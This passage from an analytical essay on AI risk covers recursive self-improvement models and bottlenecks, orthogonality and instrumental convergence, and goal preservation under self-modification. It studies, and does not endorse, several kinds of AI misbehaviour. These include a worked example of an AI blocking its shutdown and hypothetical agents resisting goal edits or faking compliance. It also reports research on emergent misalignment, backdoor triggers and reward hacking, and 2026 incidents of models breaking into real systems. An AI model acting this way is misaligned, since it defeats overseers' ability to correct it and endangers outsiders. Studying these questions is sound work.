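| Third | 6.0 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Total | 33.7 | 60.0 | 87.4 |

Software becomes 32 times better in every column, which takes just under three years in the first and a little over seven in the last. So even the slowing case involves a lot of change, and people can reject an explosion without believing that AI will stop improving.

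The model breaks down when run for long enough. At B = 0.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, which is impossible. The tenth doubling would take only 16 days, which isn't enough time for a large training run, and there must be some limit to how much work a given chip can do. L and B may also change along the way. A single number for "software" also hides differences between skills, so a company's agents could become far better at coding while their judgement hardly improved.

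The model also starts from full automation, so it doesn't describe Anthropic today. We can't tell from METR's result which column of the table comes next. If AI has given researchers a one-time boost, the line of test scores would get steeper and then stay straight, whereas in a runaway it would keep bending upwards. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, but a year of data from one company is too little to distinguish a steeper line from a curve.

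### The dispute over bottlenecks

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have made the most detailed case for a runaway based on software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden consider values of L divided by B from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress speeds up when this ratio is above 1. Davidson estimates a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. At the middle value, with L = 1, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and a fairly small error in L or B would turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

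The philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density doubling at a steady rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do.

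The chip example is weaker evidence against a runaway than it first appears. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. For the pace to stay constant, L has to be about five times B. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip density, as the model assumes for automated AI research, progress would have sped up greatly. AI software may not have a similar ratio, and progress in chips also needed ever more expensive factories. Still, the runaway argument already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so its critics need to show that the difficulty grows faster than the supply of researchers.

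Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation to take much longer, is sceptical of an explosion in software alone in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). His reason is that AI companies have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and better software doesn't add any chips. It is also hard to separate the effects of researchers and compute in the historical record, because companies increased both together.

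A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that research effort combines AI researchers and chips:

research effort = (researchers)^a × (chips)^(1 − a)

If the number of chips is fixed, L shrinks to a × L. In the fastest column of the table, where L = 1 and B = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last if a = 0.6, which is still a mild acceleration. If a = 0.4, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long, so there is no runaway. Two people who disagree only about how much research depends on experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

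Davidson replies that AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop the bad ones sooner, so a shortage of compute might only become serious late in the process. This is plausible up to a point, but relying on small experiments is risky, as shown by the agents whose supervision method failed to transfer to full-size models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also sees compute as a possible limit that could matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. METR found no sign that compute, data or algorithms would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the result.

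Some limits come from the work itself. By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can never become more than five times faster. Speeding up the other four fifths by 52 times, the gain in Anthropic's test, would give:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/52) ≈ 4.6

The same reasoning helps explain why people inside AI companies report much larger gains than the overall figures show. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence. But if it were accurate, and AI had caused the whole 1.9-fold acceleration, then AI would have sped up only about half of what determines the company's pace. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's assessment, estimates that AI speeds up engineering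 by 1.6 times but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and progress also comes from bigger training runs.

Naam thinks that tests like those behind METR's index exaggerate what AI can do in real work. By his calculation, AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, while forecasts based on test scores give task lengths more than 30 times as long. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory without people, but it is less relevant to how much AI helps researchers now. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if its mistakes are quick to spot.

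Today's bottlenecks also may not last. When Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic then had Claude review every change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. It would have missed the rest, so AI has eased the bottleneck without removing it. AI may ease the bottleneck in research judgement too, or that may require an idea nobody has had yet.

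On current evidence, AI looks more likely than not to greatly speed up AI research at the leading companies with people still involved, and some of that speedup has already happened. A runaway is much harder to predict, because it depends on how much smaller experiments can get and whether AI can learn to do the remaining parts of the research. Even if bottlenecks prevent a runaway, progress could still be fast. A process limited to a fivefold speedup by Amdahl's law would make five years of progress every year.

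### What speed has to do with danger

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to notice and correct a problem. Suppose a company needs two months to test a new model properly. In the fastest column of the table, the first doubling takes 12 months, so testing takes a sixth of that time. By the fifth doubling, it takes two thirds. The seventh doubling takes only a month and a half, so the next generation is ready before the company has finished testing the last one. The company then has to wait, test less or let AI do the testing.

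Letting AI do the testing might work. If automated research improves safety methods as quickly as it improves capabilities, people would fall behind by less than the raw speed suggests. Companies can also assign more people to the problem. At OpenAI, recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. But Amdahl's law also applies to checking, and the hardest step to speed up may be a person's decision about whether to trust the result.

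We can't infer from a fast loop what goals the resulting systems will have. Anthropic describes two possible outcomes of full automation. In one, the rare cases of misalignment in today's models build up as each model trains the next, until people lose control. In the other, the models are well enough aligned to find safety methods that people have missed, or to stop development if they can't find any. The growth model fits both outcomes equally well because neither L nor B represents the systems' goals. Slow improvement wouldn't guarantee safety either, since a system that took 20 years to become more capable than its makers could still end up in conflict with them.

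For now, the speed of progress also depends on people's decisions. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened security and monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but METR found in October that Anthropic was still progressing about twice as fast as before.

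## Does being non-human make a mind dangerous?

According to one well-known argument, an AI's goals will probably be bad for humans simply because the AI isn't human. The first of its three claims is that human minds are a tiny part of all the minds that could exist, so an artificial one could have very strange goals. The second is that greater intelligence wouldn't correct those goals. The third is that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay running and gather resources, which can bring it into conflict with people.

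### The case that it does

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a map of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot on the map, because they share one brain design. Artificial minds could be almost anywhere else, and two of them might differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia. Bostrom (2012) similarly writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have vastly different personalities, but their brains would look nearly identical side by side. Even an alien might care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would probably have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

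The map of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an AI will think like us, but it can't show that AI is dangerous. A space that large contains harmless minds as well as harmful ones, so a non-human mind isn't necessarily dangerous. Developers also don't choose minds from that space at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but that tells you very little about what is in a library, because authors don't choose letters at random either.

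The second step is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. A highly intelligent agent could therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent and so might not stay intelligent for long.

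Some people object that a truly intelligent mind would work out what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom replies that this could be true of a fully rational mind without being true of every intelligent one. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom's reply seems right, and his narrow sense of intelligence is the relevant one for safety, because skill at planning would help an AI get its way. But the thesis is only about which goals an intelligent mind could have, not which ones a trained system is likely to have.

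The third step is Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its makers took special care. As in Russell's argument about switching a machine off, nobody would have to program this in. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

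Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as survival, resources and better technology, would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent may pursue these things only as a means to its goals, much as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

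A small example shows how the reasoning works. An AI has the single goal of getting a long book translated, and its operators plan to switch it off tonight. If it keeps running, there is a 90% chance that the translation will be ready on time. If it goes off, somebody else might do the work, and the chance is 20%. The AI can accept the shutdown or try to block it, and blocking works half the time. The chances of a finished translation are then:

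accept: 0.20

try to block: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55

An AI that cared only about the translation would therefore try to block the shutdown. It would do the same if its goal were to count sand or cure a disease, as long as the chances were similar.

The example leaves out what the attempt might cost. Blocking is the better choice only if:

p × (a − b) > c

where p is the chance that blocking works, a and b are the chances of reaching the goal with the AI on and off, and c is whatever the AI loses by trying, measured on the same scale. In the example the left side is 0.35. An AI that gave obedience more weight than that would accept the shutdown. So would an AI with only a 10% chance of success if trying cost it more than 0.07. The third step is therefore much less automatic than it first looks, and it depends both on what else the AI cares about and on how well people have guarded the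 switch.

### The argument from evolved drives

Critics think the argument projects human psychology onto machines. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that being clever isn't the same as wanting something. Humans often combine intelligence with a wish to dominate because they are products of natural selection, a competitive process. People design AI, so they don't need to give it that wish.

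LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and have more children, so people easily confuse it with the desire for dominance. But intelligence is a tool for survival, like horns or claws, and having it doesn't create a desire to dominate. LeCun told Time magazine in 2024 that even among humans, the cleverest people aren't generally the ones who want to rule over others.

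Pinker's premise is almost the same as the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal, it brings neither a wish to dominate nor kindness. The disagreement is about whether a machine with no wish for power would still seek power as a means. In the translation example, the AI blocks the shutdown without fear, anger or ambition. The argument from evolved drives is a good reply to people who expect machines to be naturally aggressive, at least unless competition between AIs recreates those drives. But it doesn't address Omohundro's argument about seeking power as a means.

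Pinker does try to answer him with a second argument. He thinks it makes no sense to imagine a machine clever enough to outwit humanity but too foolish to see that its makers didn't want to be harmed, because weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. This is partly convincing. A very capable AI would probably understand what people meant, but it could do so without caring, as a con artist understands what victims want. In the formula, people's objections add to c only if the AI gives them some weight, and we can't infer from its intelligence that it will.

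LeCun also has reasons for optimism that don't depend on evolution. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared his statements on a podcast with those of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects defences to appear alongside new threats, as they have with earlier technologies.

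An AI might be dangerous through indifference, even if it isn't aggressive. Yudkowsky worries that an AI needn't hate you to find another use for the atoms you are made of. People do a lot of harm this way, as when a company floods a valley for a reservoir without bearing any grudge against the animals there. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mentions a small artificial case in which an agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful. When researchers moved the agent somewhere new, it destroyed the forest.

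A mind can do harm without aggression, but indifference alone isn't enough for it to do harm on a large scale. The harm also has to help the agent reach its goal or be a side effect of something that does, and the agent has to be powerful enough to cause it. An indifferent agent has no reason to go after people who aren't in its way. Indifference is still worrying because the agent doesn't see harm to people as a reason against acting, so the only drawbacks left in c are practical ones, such as wasted time and the risk of failure.

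### What the formal results support

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents this ignorance by giving every way the world could go a random value, so that no outcome has an advantage from the start. Then he works out whether Sia is still more likely to make some choices than others.

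Gallow first notes that something may be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Likewise, an AI sent out for milk would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

His results support part of the thesis. If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are, but with more options or a series of choices, three biases appear.

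The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an act could lead to several outcomes with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on. If Sia's random desires follow a bell curve, the spread in how much she might value the act is proportional to:

√(P₁² + P₂² + …)

This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be her favourite, but also more likely to be her least favourite.

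The second bias is towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple cases. However, Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires this.

The third is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of four other prizes tomorrow. Today's prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she waits 80% of the time.

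Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Sia might even leave more to chance by making herself smarter, since she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards. A bias towards more choices also isn't the same as a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same decision again. Other things being equal, a random Sia is more likely to play than to stop in the first round, because playing can lead to further choices. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

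These results seriously weaken the claim that a mind with random desires would cause a catastrophe by default. But Sia is very different from a trained AI. She may care about every detail of how she gets something done, so her random desires are as likely to count against a particular method as in favour of it. The AI in the translation example cares only about the result, so only practical drawbacks count against a useful method. Developers often reward AI for completing tasks, which could produce an agent more like the translator than Sia. Gallow concludes that researchers need to study what desires real systems will have.

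Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against this critique. He defines an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probability. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is usually such an option, because an agent that stays on can do nothing and get much the same result as if it were off. In Gallow's model, being on but doing nothing is a different outcome from being off, and Sia might care about the difference. Much of the dispute about survival therefore depends on whether an agent cares only about results or also about how they come about.

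Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will probably choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. The better option depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

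| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

Which option gives an agent more power depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants help with the best case.

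The instrumental convergence thesis holds that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts much more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost total power, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with that much power. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky, the thesis may predict very little. The danger therefore depends partly on circumstances. People can keep an AI's chance of gaining almost total power low, and the risk of trying high, by not letting any one system get close to it.

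Thorstad argues that even a general tendency to seek power wouldn't be enough for a catastrophe, because AIs would have to seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control. He notes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which can seek power without destroying every rival because they may also give some weight to the welfare of people abroad. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin raises a more basic objection, arguing that the existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal don't support dangerous convergence.

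Thorstad also challenges the best-known mathematical result on the other side. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under most ways of assigning rewards in their model, agents do better by keeping their options open. Shutdown leaves no further options, so most of these agents avoid it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a huge "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. By the same method of counting, most agents would now enter Dreamland. If one replies that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do, and the original result is much weaker too.

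### How human are today's models?

Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he has values that compete with money. Whether an AI has such values depends on how people train it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) quotes Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, who in 2023 called language models alien and saw no reason to expect a huge pile of mathematics to be normal. The machinery of language models is certainly very unlike a brain, but they learn mostly from human writing, which is full of human aims, manners and moral opinions.

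In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Today's chatbots usually give sensible answers to moral questions, and building one that cared only about sand would take deliberate effort. Bostrom also listed inheritance as one way to predict an AI's motives, because a digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives. Training on human text is a much looser kind of inheritance, but it still makes a goal like counting sand less likely.

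Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the relevant values, but much weaker evidence of what it would do during a long task when nobody had raised a moral question.

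Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and models can learn from that too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily it can surface. They gave GPT-4o a short extra round of training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

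In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered. The model also hadn't simply lost its safety training, because it still refused many harmful requests. In another test, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Its other answers were then misaligned only when the trigger was present, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem.

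Later work explains this in terms of characters. A language model learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, including villains, and further training gets it to play a helpful assistant most of the time. A malicious character would write secretly harmful code, so fine-tuning the model on such code may bring out that character in other situations.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that was especially strong when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

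The explanation also fits the results of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated.

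These results don't fit either of the original arguments well. The misaligned models' bad answers, including the fantasies about ruling over others, were recognisably human, unlike what we would expect from random points on Yudkowsky's map. LeCun and Zador are right that AI didn't evolve a desire for dominance, but humans did, and a model that learns from their writing can pick up how people with that desire talk, and perhaps how they act. Making AI more like humans therefore isn't a reliable way to make it safe.

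### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it will act, so cases in which models did real damage are better evidence of motive. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the tests as a simulation, but the models had access to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. It found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned task, so its findings don't suggest hostility to people.

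This is much closer to the translation example than to a rebellion, because the models were carrying out a task and gave too little weight to possible harm to outsiders. It also shows the limits of Thorstad's point about moral understanding, since a model that can explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong may still do it when the task seems to require it.

This evidence is also limited. The task in these tests was to attack a computer system, with the usual safeguards against hacking off, so we can't tell from them how often models would behave like this in ordinary work. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and in July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. But it reports that its newer models take harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the most serious case, though still at rates it considers concerning. It thinks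 changes in training may explain some of the improvement. If so, the recklessness comes at least partly from how developers train these models, which they can change.

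## Would an AI that can rewrite itself keep the goals it was given?

Developers can retrain a reckless model, but that helps less if the model later rewrites itself or trains its own successor. The AI might then hold on to its goals so firmly that nobody can correct a mistake in them, or its goals might drift away from what its makers intended. Most of the theory predicts that goals will stay fixed, but experiments on real systems have mostly found drift.

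### Judging a new goal by the old one

The classical argument that an agent would keep its goals comes from the same 2008 Omohundro paper as the chess-playing robot. An agent considering a new goal has to judge the change by some standard, and the obvious one is its current goal. A future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one, so the agent rejects the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups goal preservation with self-preservation because both keep a future version of the agent working towards the same goal.

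Suppose an AI cares only about how many books it translates, and someone offers it an edit that would make it care only about recording audiobooks. It has enough computing time for 100 translations a year or 300 recordings:

| | Translations | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Accept the edit | 0 | 300 |

The AI's present goal values keeping the goal at 100 and accepting the edit at 0, so the AI refuses. After the edit, it would value keeping the old goal at 0 and accepting the edit at 300, and would approve of the change. But those later values don't affect the decision, because the AI doesn't have them yet. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children for much the same reason, even if they knew they would be content afterwards.

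Whether the AI should refuse depends on the alternatives, though. Suppose the operators offer a milder edit, after which the AI would split its time evenly and translate 50 books a year. If it refuses, there is a chance q that they replace it with a system that only makes recordings. Refusing is then worth an expected (1 − q) × 100 translations a year, so the AI should accept the edit whenever q is above 0.5. Bostrom allowed for exceptions like this, such as an agent that alters its goals to make a better impression on others who can inspect them. The agent is still serving its present goal, and would serve it even better by only pretending to change, if it could do so undetected.

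### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

Every action in their model has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the goal or decision rule that the agent will use at the next step. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each situation a score u between 0 and 1. The agent adds up its future scores, giving later ones less weight:

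total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Because γ is a number below 1, the total can never be more than 1 / (1 − γ).

One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The interface has a bug that lets the agent, by typing a certain command, replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is a whole game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it (γ = 0.9), so the highest possible total is 10. The agent now wins half its games. After the edit it would win only one in ten, because every move would have the same utility.

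A hedonistic agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but it predicts its future moves as if the edit would make no difference to them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that the edit would make it play badly. Counting from the next game on, they value the two options like this:

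| Agent | Leave the goal alone | Make the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant agent does not aim to change itself, but nothing stops it from doing so carelessly. Everitt and colleagues count accidental damage as self-modification, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

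The proof for the realistic agent considers one rewrite at a time. Suppose the agent currently makes the best choices by its original goal. If it adopted a new decision rule that would choose worse in some situation it might meet, its expected total by that goal would be lower than if it kept the old rule, so adopting the new rule would not be the best choice. The next version therefore also makes the best choices by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies to every later version. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as ones that speed up its code. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one of an agent's best plans leaves its goal unchanged, whereas this proof shows that every best plan does, apart from harmless edits.

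Keeping the original goal is reassuring only if that goal was right. The model measures an agent's performance by its first utility function, so "safe" changes are safe only by that measure. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal would resist its designers' attempts to fix it. This resistance could also undermine one popular remedy, letting an AI start with a rough goal and learn what people value. If learning works by replacing the utility function, a realistic agent would prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

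The theorem also has a large gap because it covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. A realistic chess player might still hack the chess program to report wins that never happened. The model assumes that the agent has complete information about which actions will edit it and what each edit will do, which no existing AI system has about itself.

### Would it set its own score to the maximum?

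Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, predicts almost the opposite of what Omohundro does. His example is a puzzle in which an AI slides eight numbered blocks around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. A solved grid scores 100 minus the number of moves, and an unsolved one scores zero minus the number of moves. From the starting position, the AI can solve the puzzle in two moves, for a score of 98. Menezes then adds a move that changes the scoring rule so that every position is worth infinity. No ordinary moves can beat that score, so the AI changes the rule and never moves the blocks again.

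Menezes thinks every superintelligence that people design will eventually change its own utility function and go inert. Its makers could try to lock the function, but a superintelligence could by definition get past any lock humans devise. The exception is an AI that comes out of an evolutionary process, because evolution eliminates anything that stops trying to persist. Menezes therefore concludes that protecting a designed AI's goal makes it more dangerous, because the longer the lock holds, the more time the AI has to do harm or start an evolutionary process of its own before it goes inert.

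The prediction depends on which rule the AI uses to score the edit. Menezes uses the new rule, which makes his AI a hedonistic agent. A realistic agent uses the old rule, under which spending one move on the edit and leaving the puzzle unsolved scores −1, so it would solve the puzzle and score 98 instead. Being more intelligent doesn't make an agent more likely to use the new rule. If anything, it makes the agent better at foreseeing that its edited self would stop working. Menezes may well be right that no lock would stop a superintelligence from making the edit, but a realistic agent wouldn't want to make it.

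Hedonistic agents are still a concern because people might build one by accident. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can have an incentive to modify itself when designers build it to maximise its score at every moment, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards.

Such an agent also might not go inert. In Menezes's version, a single edit brings an infinite score, so staying alive adds nothing. In the chess example, each step adds at most 1. An agent that had set its score to the maximum would expect a total of 10 if it ran forever, but only about 6.5 if someone were going to switch it off after ten games. It would have a reason to prevent the shutdown and no other aim to restrain it. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and warn that it could be hard to stop. They also describe a harmless kind that doesn't care whether it is running, but leave open which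 conditions would produce each kind.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

A realistic agent keeps its goal because of how its designers made it value the future. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to cover almost any intelligent agent, including very strange ones, so they need to explain why such an agent would value the future in this way.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't give an AI a reason to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable steps towards one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it allows a rational agent to have any goal. But an agent that drops a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it no longer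 has that goal to pursue.

In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong, a sceptical commenter asks Southan about Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The commenter thinks she goes against her goal on Monday night. Southan replies that she is never irrational, because she never fails to act on a goal she still has. By Tuesday, eating cake is no longer her goal. He admits that cake isn't the best case for the argument.

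A critic in the same discussion responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is giving up something she needs to get it. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this kind of objection. They answer that the rule against giving up necessary means has an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure comes only after the goal is gone.

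The critic is right about Marian, but the timing problem does apply to some goals. Someone who wants a sandwich because they are hungry wouldn't mind if the hunger went away, but someone who wants a sick friend to recover would mind if they were about to stop caring, because the friend would still be sick. Marian wants the wall to be blue, and it can fail to be blue whether or not she still cares. An agent therefore has a reason to protect a goal about how the world turns out, but not a goal of only satisfying whatever it wants at the time.

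Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it and is usually rational. He also finds it plausible that developers will build AIs that protect their goals, but he thinks this would result from how those AIs work and not from rationality alone. Gallow similarly finds a bias and not a requirement, since an agent with random desires is only somewhat more likely to keep them. So an AI could change its goals without being stupid or broken, and goal preservation is at most something to expect by default.

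The argument is weaker still if the AI has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that a means which helps an agent with one goal needn't help with its goals taken together. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies equally to keeping a goal. If the translating AI also wanted to keep its operators' trust, it might let them edit its love of translation.

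### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that wants to keep its goals still has to work out whether a change to itself would preserve them. This is hardest when the change makes it more intelligent. In Nautilus, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares points out that an agent can reason about smarter successors only in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

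One abstract approach, the Gödel machine, requires a proof before the program rewrites itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber gives the program axioms describing its own code, hardware and utility function. Part of the program searches for proofs about possible rewrites of any of its code, including the code that does the searching. The proof must show that making a rewrite is better than continuing to search, so the program doesn't settle for a small improvement when waiting would be better.

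In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied the case where the successor also works by proof. They wanted agents to approve successors much like themselves, with similar goals, and for those successors to do the same, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor. The simplest way of doing this conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

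Löb's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. One might want such a system to prove that it is reliable, meaning that any statement it can prove is true. According to the theorem, a system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system can therefore prove itself reliable only on questions it has already answered. For example, if a system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1", it could also prove the false statement 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

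This blocks the approval of a successor in four steps:

1. The parent will build the successor only after proving that all the successor's actions will be safe.
2. The successor follows the same rule, so it takes an action only after proving that the action is safe.
3. The parent can't go through those actions one by one, because it can't predict what a smarter agent will do. It has to prove a general claim instead, that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
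4. If the successor uses the same axioms as the parent, this amounts to the parent proving that its own proofs are trustworthy, which it can't do.

A parent AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can then approve only an even weaker one, so over many generations the descendants would get steadily worse at reasoning instead of better.

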